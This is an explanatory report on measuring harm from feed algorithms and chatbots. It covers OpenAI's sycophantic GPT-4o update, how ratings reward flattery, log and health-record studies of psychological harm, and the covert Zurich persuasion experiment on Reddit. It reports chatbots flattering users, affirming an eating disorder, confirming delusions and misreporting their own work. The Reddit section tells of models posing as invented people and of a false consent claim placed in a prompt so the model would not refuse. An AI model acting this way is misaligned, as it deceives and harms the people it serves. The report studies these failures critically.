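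People who write posts are stakeholders too. In an experiment they lose a few hundred readers at most, but under a platform-wide change some could lose most of their audience. The classifier labelled 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds, so even a rule that ignores party would affect the two groups unequally. The fairness of that depends on the classifier's accuracy, which somebody would have to check continually.

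### Meta's changing baseline

Working with a platform solves some of these problems, because the company can change the feed on every device and record what people do. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to move consenting users from the normal algorithm to a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Andrew Guess et al., 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

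Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s* argues that a chronological feed is a poor baseline, since it can fill with posts from every group a user has joined and from anyone who posts all day. That is a reasonable criticism of most of these studies. Comparing the algorithm with a chronological feed gives little evidence of how either compares with a feed designed to serve users well.

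A more serious dispute concerned changes to the algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed around the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the control group's feed changed partway through, which the published study did not report. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time.

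The original study had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or 0.591 times as high. A rough calculation shows how much the changes could matter. Suppose that they caused the entire 24% fall, applied for the whole experiment and left the chronological feed alone. Without them, the ratio would have been

0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78

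so the normal algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content, roughly half the reported difference. The true correction is probably smaller, because the first 40 days of the experiment came before the election. On the other hand, the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, so the numbers don't fit together exactly. The dispute probably changes the size of the result more than its direction. It also leaves open whether the normal algorithm affects political attitudes, since the users in the control group were not on the normal algorithm for the whole period.

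Independent studies are free of the company's influence, but they have the same problem. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have altered its algorithm during the *Nature* experiment without telling anyone. Random assignment would still give a fair comparison between the two feeds as they were that summer, but readers couldn't tell exactly which algorithm the result describes. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows it is under study could improve its feed until the researchers leave. They want platforms to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms. Dated disclosures would at least let outside researchers check whether a change fell within their study.

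## Testing changes on live users: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Chatbot companies, like social media platforms, run A/B tests on their own users. They give the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of accounts, then compare it with the old one on measures such as ratings and how many people come back the next day. If the new version does well, they typically release it in stages, to perhaps 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone. They keep the old version ready so that they can switch back, which is called a rollback.

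In April 2025 OpenAI ran an A/B test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The results looked good, but the version OpenAI released was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in the week of the rollback and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates.

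| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published the fuller account |

Some of the flattery was comic. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies could have hurt someone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. It quotes part of ChatGPT's answer: "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

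The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. An A/B test normally compares a new version with the one just before it, so if each update flatters users slightly more than the last, no single test will show a large change.

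### The checks that passed

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on question sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the model generally did well. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with misuse by malicious users. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

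The A/B test also went well. According to four employees, users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI does not say how many users were in the test or how long it ran.

The only warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI knew of the doubts and released the model because users had liked it.

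That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development, and that relying on a tester's feeling that something is wrong seems risky when the other scores look good. A company that let every such feeling block a launch would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a week, asked the testers to write down what bothered them, and counted how often it happened.

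### When the test shares the bias of the training

The update also added a reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that earn high rewards. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Researchers already had reason to expect this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed human preference data that Anthropic had used for training. Raters favoured truthful replies, other things being equal, but they also favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs. Such a match was consistently among the best predictors of which reply they chose.

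Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In their idealised model of training,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that every flattering reply earns a reward Δ higher than every candid one. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(βΔ). If the old model flattered people with bad plans 30% of the time and βΔ is 1, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the new model flatters them 54% of the time. A model that flattered them only 1% of the time would go up to just 2.7%.

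Now suppose the company runs an A/B test of these two versions, again using thumbs-up ratings. Users approve of 70% of flattering replies and 60% of candid ones. Candid replies actually help the user 90% of the time, and flattering ones 40%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 30% | 54% |
| Thumbs up | 63.0% | 65.4% |
| Replies that help the user | 75% | 63% |

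The change in approval is the increase in flattery multiplied by users' preference for it:

(0.54 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.024

This is positive whenever flattery increases and users prefer it, no matter how much harm the flattery does. With 100,000 independent ratings in each group, the gap would be about 11 times its standard error, and a larger test would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong choice.

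Counting return visits as well wouldn't help if people come back for the flattery. OpenAI needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, such as whether the model's advice changes when the same plan is presented as a stranger's, or how the advice has turned out a month later.

OpenAI hasn't published the ratings from its test, so outsiders can't check how closely this example fits. HH also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher information. Users may have liked those improvements and only tolerated the flattery, and testing all the changes together can't show whether they did.

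### Do people prefer a flattering chatbot?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version was instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified, the other to treat them as unjustified. Those given the agreeable version rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

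The comparison favours the flattering chatbot because the alternative was instructed to find fault. People may dislike being told off without preferring flattery to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The conflicts in this experiment were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Agreeable replies made these participants 43% to 62% more convinced that they were right.

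*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Yet human users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version in each of two studies, the researchers could have missed a small difference.

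Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that more flattery can reduce approval. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a version with extra sycophancy as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. The standard version was already sycophantic, about as much as the average of 54 other models. Talking to it still moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with not talking to a chatbot, probably because its advice also contained useful information.

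Approval therefore seems to rise with agreement up to roughly the level of current commercial models, then level off or fall. That would help explain why many users complained about HH, but it makes HH's success in the A/B test more puzzling. Perhaps people in the test liked its other improvements, or had not yet seen enough flattery to tire of it. The people who complained online were also not a random sample of users.

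Many users may not notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and most couldn't tell the two apart. They rated both about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But people can describe what a chatbot did when researchers ask more specific questions. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on traits such as uncritical agreement, and gave highly sycophantic ones much higher scores than less sycophantic ones (a difference of 2.3 standard deviations). The chatbots in that study may have been easier to tell apart, but a company could still add a few of these questions to an A/B test at very little cost.

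### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

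Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up on one reply, but it may share some of the same bias. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. Many of them would presumably have reported high satisfaction after a year or more. Some may have been dependent on the model and others may have had good reasons to prefer it, but a satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between them.

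Commercial pressure also continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Can a company experiment on people who haven't agreed?

The best-known dispute about this concerns Facebook. For one week in 2012, researchers reduced the number of positive posts in some users' news feeds and the number of negative posts in others'. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), which covered 689,003 users, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. The changes were very small, and word counts are a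 rough measure of how people felt.

Critics mainly objected that nobody had agreed to take part. Users had accepted Facebook's data policy when they signed up, but the researchers didn't tell them about the experiment or give them a chance to refuse. PNAS later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which noted the questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out. US legal requirements for ethics board review mostly don't apply to experiments that companies run on their own users.

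Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) argue in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that such objections are often inconsistent. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they found that people often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised comparison of the two. For example, people may accept a hospital printing safety steps on staff badges or hanging them on the wall, but object if it tries each on half the wards to see which works. Meyer told Nautilus that without experiments, policies depend on the intuitions of whoever is in charge. In slides for a 2019 talk, she says that organisations able to randomise often have an ethical duty to do so.

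Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the finding. They argue that people dislike an experiment only as much as they dislike its worse version, which average ratings can hide. If half the public rates policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half does the reverse, each policy averages 3. But everyone expects the experiment to give some people the policy they themselves rate at 1, so they may rate the experiment at 1 too. When they corrected for this problem, the aversion disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested.

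Meyer and colleagues replied that the critics' own earlier research had covered only low-stakes corporate experiments. In a follow-up summarised in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues asked each participant about both policies and the experiment. They again found that many people objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. Some people do seem to dislike randomisation itself, though the dispute leaves it unclear how common this is.

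Meyer's argument is harder to apply when one version may be harmful. It still counts against OpenAI's decision to launch, because any objection to testing a suspect model applies far more strongly to releasing it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a 1% test would have exposed about five million people to HH, while the full release exposed up to a hundred times as many.

That doesn't make the test acceptable, however. If a company has good reason to think a version is harmful, it shouldn't give it to anybody without their agreement. The Facebook experiment has this problem too, since its hypothesis implied that one of the changes would make people feel worse. Singal, a science journalist, presents the case for A/B testing by asking why it would be acceptable to impose a policy on everyone but not on half of them. That argument applies only when imposing the policy on everyone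 is acceptable.

When a company suspects that a change may be harmful, a test is easier to defend if it can detect that harm and be stopped early. OpenAI's test measured whether people liked HH, so users bore the risk of harm without anyone learning how large that risk was. It would be better to try a suspect version first on volunteers who know that its manner may have changed, and to run an ordinary A/B test only if they come to no harm. The A/B test would still be needed after the volunteer trial because volunteers may behave differently from other users.

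Cheng and colleagues show in a 2025 preprint that researchers can study flattery with consent. A university ethics board approved their experiments, participants agreed to take part, and the researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Afterwards they told each participant in the live chats that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance and that it wasn't a real judgement of the person's behaviour. A company could similarly inform users after a rollback by marking the affected conversations in their histories. Someone who had taken HH's advice about a business or a marriage would then know to reconsider it, even if they never read OpenAI's blog.

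## Finding psychological harm in conversation logs, health records and user diaries

OpenAI's test of the sycophantic update recorded whether users liked the new version, so it couldn't show whether the flattery harmed anyone. Even a better A/B test might miss severe psychological harm, which may affect fewer than one user in a thousand and take weeks to develop. Researchers have therefore looked for such harm afterwards, in conversation logs, health records and user diaries.

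### How a company searches its own conversations

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so companies use language models for most of the reading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, searched this way for conversations that might weaken users' own judgement.

1. They drew a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.
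2. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" using written definitions.
4. To protect privacy, the model described the behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without long quotations. The researchers worked from these summaries.
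5. To check the graders, the researchers compared them with human labels on a test set. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of the human grade, and the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

The estimated rate is the number of conversations with a given grade divided by the number sampled.

| Type of distortion | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
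|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user has Claude make decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The third column covers conversations that could have these effects, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. The last column counts conversations with moderate or severe potential in which the user's words suggested the distortion had happened. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and ended relationships as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, typically with reactions such as "It wasn't me."

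These rates are averages across all uses of Claude. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The figure was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so the average is a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking whether to leave her husband.

The findings on distorted beliefs concern alignment more than competence, because Claude seldom invented information in these conversations. Most often it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, for instance by replying "CONFIRMED" to a claim of persecution.

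### Starting from users who get upset

Anthropic's researchers had to define what they were looking for before they began. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tried that doesn't need a list of failures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did anything that could have caused the change, quote the evidence, and group similar cases. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

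Some of the failures were obvious to the user. ChatGPT said it would work on a task in the background, gave delivery times, and hours later said it couldn't do the work. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and lost all his data when he ran it. Other failures were less obvious. One user wanted to make a girl he was interested in cry, and ChatGPT helped him with increasingly harsh tactics. The girl had more reason to complain than he did, but she wasn't part of the conversation, and the search found it because he became anxious about whether she would reply.

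Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood can therefore help reviewers choose which conversations to check first, but it is weak evidence that any one conversation broke the rules. If, for illustration, 1% of ordinary conversations broke them, about 2% of the worsening ones would, and in the other 98% the user's mood worsened for some other reason. Sheahan doesn't give the overall rate of violations.

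### Harm that users like

A search for harm that begins with unhappy users will tend to miss people who are pleased with what is happening to them. Sharma and colleagues graded the potential for distortion in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

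The ratings differed more when the distortion seemed to have actually happened. Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, while users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave far fewer. OpenAI's method would probably catch the messages users regretted but miss a user who is pleased that Claude confirmed his suspicions about his neighbours, at least until something goes wrong.

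Users who rate conversations are not typical, and they rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. But the pattern held in every subject area, so it can't be explained by differences between subjects, such as programmers giving lower ratings than people seeking romantic advice.

The same ratings suggest that distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. The researchers don't attribute the increase to these models, because it was gradual and the people giving feedback may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic errors, fewer people will complain about bad code, so personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback.

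To find harm that users enjoy, a company could also search for conversations in which the user becomes happier as their claims become stranger. The grader would have to recognise delusions, which is difficult when it has only the user's account of the facts.

### Signs of psychosis and suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites OpenAI's data as showing that more than a million users have signs of severe distress.

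A trial would hardly ever meet these people. In the four-week loneliness trial, which had 981 participants, the expected number with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week would be

981 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.7

if the participants resembled ordinary users. The chance of having none at all is (1 − 0.0007)⁹⁸¹, or about 50%. Over four weeks the expected number could be higher, up to 2.7 if different people were affected each week, but that is still far too few to compare nine conditions.

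OpenAI's percentages describe people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Some people become psychotic or suicidal every week without any chatbot involvement, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. For those people, the alignment question is how ChatGPT replies. Counting conversations isn't enough to estimate how many people ChatGPT has made worse, because researchers would also need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

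### False alarms when harm is rare

A grader that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose that 0.07% of conversations are harmful, and that a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 700 | 999,300 |
| Flagged by the grader | 630 | 9,993 |

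The share of flags that are correct is

630 / (630 + 9,993) ≈ 5.9%

and the raw rate of flagged conversations is 1.06%, about 15 times the true rate. Researchers who know how often the grader errs can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, (0.010623 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) gives the correct rate of 0.0007, or 0.07%. But the correction is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the researchers thought that rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, they would estimate the true rate at 0.014%, a fifth of the correct figure.

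Anthropic's grader rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, so its false-alarm rate for that grade can't be much above 0.076%, which is far lower than the rate in this example. But even a rate of 0.04% would make more than half of those flags wrong.

The published check on the grader doesn't show how many of its "severe" grades are wrong, because it counts a grade as close if it is within one level of the human grade. Suppose there are five moderate conversations for every severe one, and the grader rates a tenth of the moderate ones a level too high. Even if it catches every severe case, a third of its "severe" grades will be wrong, and all of them will pass the check. The confidence interval for signs of distorted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for grading errors. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision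 estimates. They consider their rates of distortion that actually happened to be probably lower bounds, since many users never come back to report what they did. False alarms inflate the rates, and nobody has published enough to show which error is larger.

Test sets can make false alarms look rarer than they are in real use. Sheahan compared graders with human experts on a collection with a higher rate of bad behaviour than real traffic. This is a sensible way to compare graders, and it showed that newer models do better. But if half the conversations in a test set were harmful, 99% of those the imaginary grader above flagged would be harmful, compared with 6% in real use.

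The simplest remedy is for people to read a few hundred flagged conversations, with the users' permission, and count how many were flagged correctly. Missed cases are harder to count. In the example, 70 harmful conversations are among nearly a million unflagged ones, so a person would have to read about 14,000 to expect to find one. Reading the conversations that the grader rated borderline would be more efficient.

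False alarms matter much less when a company only wants to discover new kinds of failure. A search is still worthwhile if 94 flags out of 100 are useless but the other six reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies studying their own products, because they hold the logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute for those logs. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to share their chats.

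OpenAI researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, removed the last reply from each, and had five recent OpenAI models write a new one. GPT-5 Thinking graded the new replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, including mishandled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The researchers then compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

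The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 3.6, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. If the true rate of some failure were 0.07%, a typical error would put an outside researcher's estimate at about 0.02% or 0.25%. Such estimates are too rough to show whether a small change made a model safer, but good enough to distinguish a failure that occurs in 1 in 100 conversations from one that occurs in 1 in 100,000. The method also detected a failure that didn't exist when people wrote the original chats. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its search tool as a calculator, and did so about as often with WildChat prompts as with real users.

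External researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but without it the typical prediction error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. Predictions were far worse for six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks, such as lying about which tools it used.

The main weakness of this method for finding psychological harm is that WildChat conversations are short. In about two-thirds of the sample, the user sent no more than two messages, whereas the conversations in which Claude confirmed persecution stories typically ran to 30 exchanges or more. People who agree to publish their chats also probably hold back their most private troubles. Because the new model writes only the final reply, all the user's messages were written to an older model. The method can show that a new model would flatter a distressed person, but not how that person would answer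 or how the conversation would continue.

Companies could repeat this comparison with newer and longer public conversations, since only they can check the answers. Sharma and colleagues have published their definitions and grading prompts so that other companies can run the same search. Until some do, nobody can say whether Claude's rates are high or low.

### Psychiatric records in Denmark

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when nothing in the conversation looks unsafe. A doctor or nurse may notice these harms when the company that runs the chatbot can't.

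Researchers at Aarhus University searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The notes came from the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, which two of the researchers read independently before discussing any disagreements. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). A chatbot might reinforce a delusion or help someone with an eating disorder count calories.

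The Danish figure of 38 out of 53,974 patients isn't a rate of harm. It works out to 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but the match is a coincidence. Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the records contain only the cases that someone happened to mention and staff wrote down. The search would have missed a note that named a different product. Many of the 53,974 may never have used a chatbot, and a few left care before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots doesn't give a rate of harm either, because staff are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems connected to the illness.

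The notes can't establish a cause either, since some patients may have turned to a chatbot because they were already getting worse, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. The researchers acknowledge this in their paper in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

Mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over the period. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that greater staff awareness probably explained part of the increase in harmful cases. He expects many more cases to come to light. Clinics could measure how common such cases are among new patients by asking all of them the same few questions about chatbot use.

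The wider literature has the same gap. Hudon, a psychiatrist in Montreal, notes that reports of psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots come largely from journalists rather than verified clinical data. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. A scoping review can show which harms researchers have described, but it can't determine how common they are from scattered case reports. A panel at the US National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* event reached a similar view, which the Academy summarised as "Chatbots are Likely Harming People, But We Can’t Measure How Much".

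### Diaries of misalignment

Logs and medical notes record what someone typed or what a doctor noticed, but not what the user was trying to do or why a reply bothered her. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, a study led from Delft University of Technology, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 academics who used chatbots in their research to keep a "misalignment diary" in the two weeks before a workshop. Whenever a reply didn't fit the situation, the participants noted what they had wanted, what the chatbot did, how they tried to fix it and how it turned out. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed why those moments had mattered to them.

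Several entries describe problems that a grader would probably miss. One participant asked for publications about movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. Each item could be accurate, and only someone who wanted a wider view would see a fault. Another participant, planning research with vulnerable people, asked for advice on protecting them from distress. The chatbot suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis didn't fit her research approach, and she found this suggestion ethically troubling. A third spent longer correcting a chatbot's drawing than it would have taken to draw it herself. In a log, her long session could easily be mistaken for keen engagement.

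Diaries can also record a user's decision to stop using a chatbot. Some participants saw giving up as a reasonable response to misalignment, but a log only shows that the messages ended, which also happens when a user is satisfied.

The study had only twelve participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common these problems are. The researchers deliberately defined misalignment broadly, so the diary entries mix plain errors, such as invented sources, with conflicts over values. Keeping the diary may also have made participants more critical. Because the study was about research work, it found more irritation and wasted time than psychological harm.

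A diary study of psychological harm would need different questions. If a chatbot supports a user's delusions, he won't record that as misalignment, because he feels that only the chatbot understands him. He could still record how long he slept, whom he spoke to and how many hours he spent chatting with it. If he also agreed to share his chat logs, researchers could see whether his sleep got worse before or after the conversations changed. They would need a clinician on call and a plan for responding to alarming entries.

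### Privacy, and people nobody can reach

Users whose conversations are used in a company's study have usually agreed only to its general terms and settings. The Danish patients weren't asked either, because the region's legal office waived consent, as Danish law allows. Denmark also doesn't require ethics board approval for studies based only on health records. Such work would be hard to do otherwise, because asking 54,000 patients for permission would be slow, and those who refused might be the most unwell.

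The people in these studies are protected mainly by researchers not publishing their words. The Danish researchers couldn't describe the 38 cases in detail, or give exact numbers for the smaller groups, in case someone recognised a patient. Anthropic's researchers saw summaries instead of conversations, and found during development that the summaries didn't always match the conversations. These privacy measures made the evidence in both studies harder for anyone else to check.

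Protecting users' privacy can also prevent anyone from helping them. Some of the conversations in Anthropic's sample mention suicidal thoughts, abuse at home or strangulation, but researchers who read only a summary of a group of conversations can't contact the individual users, and by then it may be too late. A company that can detect such conversations in a study could run the same grader during live conversations. If false alarms are as common as in the example above, 94 out of 100 flags would be mistaken, so the company shouldn't call the police because of a flag alone. It could have the chatbot ask how the person is and suggest someone to talk to, which does little harm when the flag is wrong.

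## The secret persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tried to change the minds of a Reddit forum's members by having language models join its debates through accounts presented as human. The members were given no choice about talking to a chatbot, unlike people whose conversations end up in a chatbot company's study.

On r/changemyview, someone posts an opinion and others argue against it. A poster whose view changes, even partly, awards the reply a delta (∆). The forum has almost four million members and bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. The Decoder reports that the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

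Some of the accounts invented a personal history. *META*, the post in which the forum's moderators told members about the experiment (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints a comment from another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The planned instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, told the model not to lie about facts but let it make up a persona and past experiences.

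### Sixteen drafts for every reply

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A language model filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
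4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked a winner by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post.

| Condition | What the model worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's guessed traits | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
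| Community aligned | The post, after extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Profiling the Reddit users made no detectable difference. With about 160 posts in each condition, the gap of 1.2 percentage points between personalised and generic replies has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The profiling was also one of the most intrusive parts of the study. The prompt, reprinted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, included a false statement that the users had given informed consent. The researchers presumably added this so that the model wouldn't refuse.

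The models otherwise did roughly what the researchers asked, so the experiment is evidence about misuse more than misalignment. But it does show that a model can serve its operator well while poorly serving the person it is talking to.

No journal reviewed these results. The researchers agreed in April 2025 not to publish them, because people objected to how the experiment was run, not because anyone had found an error.

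### Advice the researchers could ignore

The project went to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the application covered four studies of whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers broke the forum's rules and did not tell participants about the experiment until it was over.

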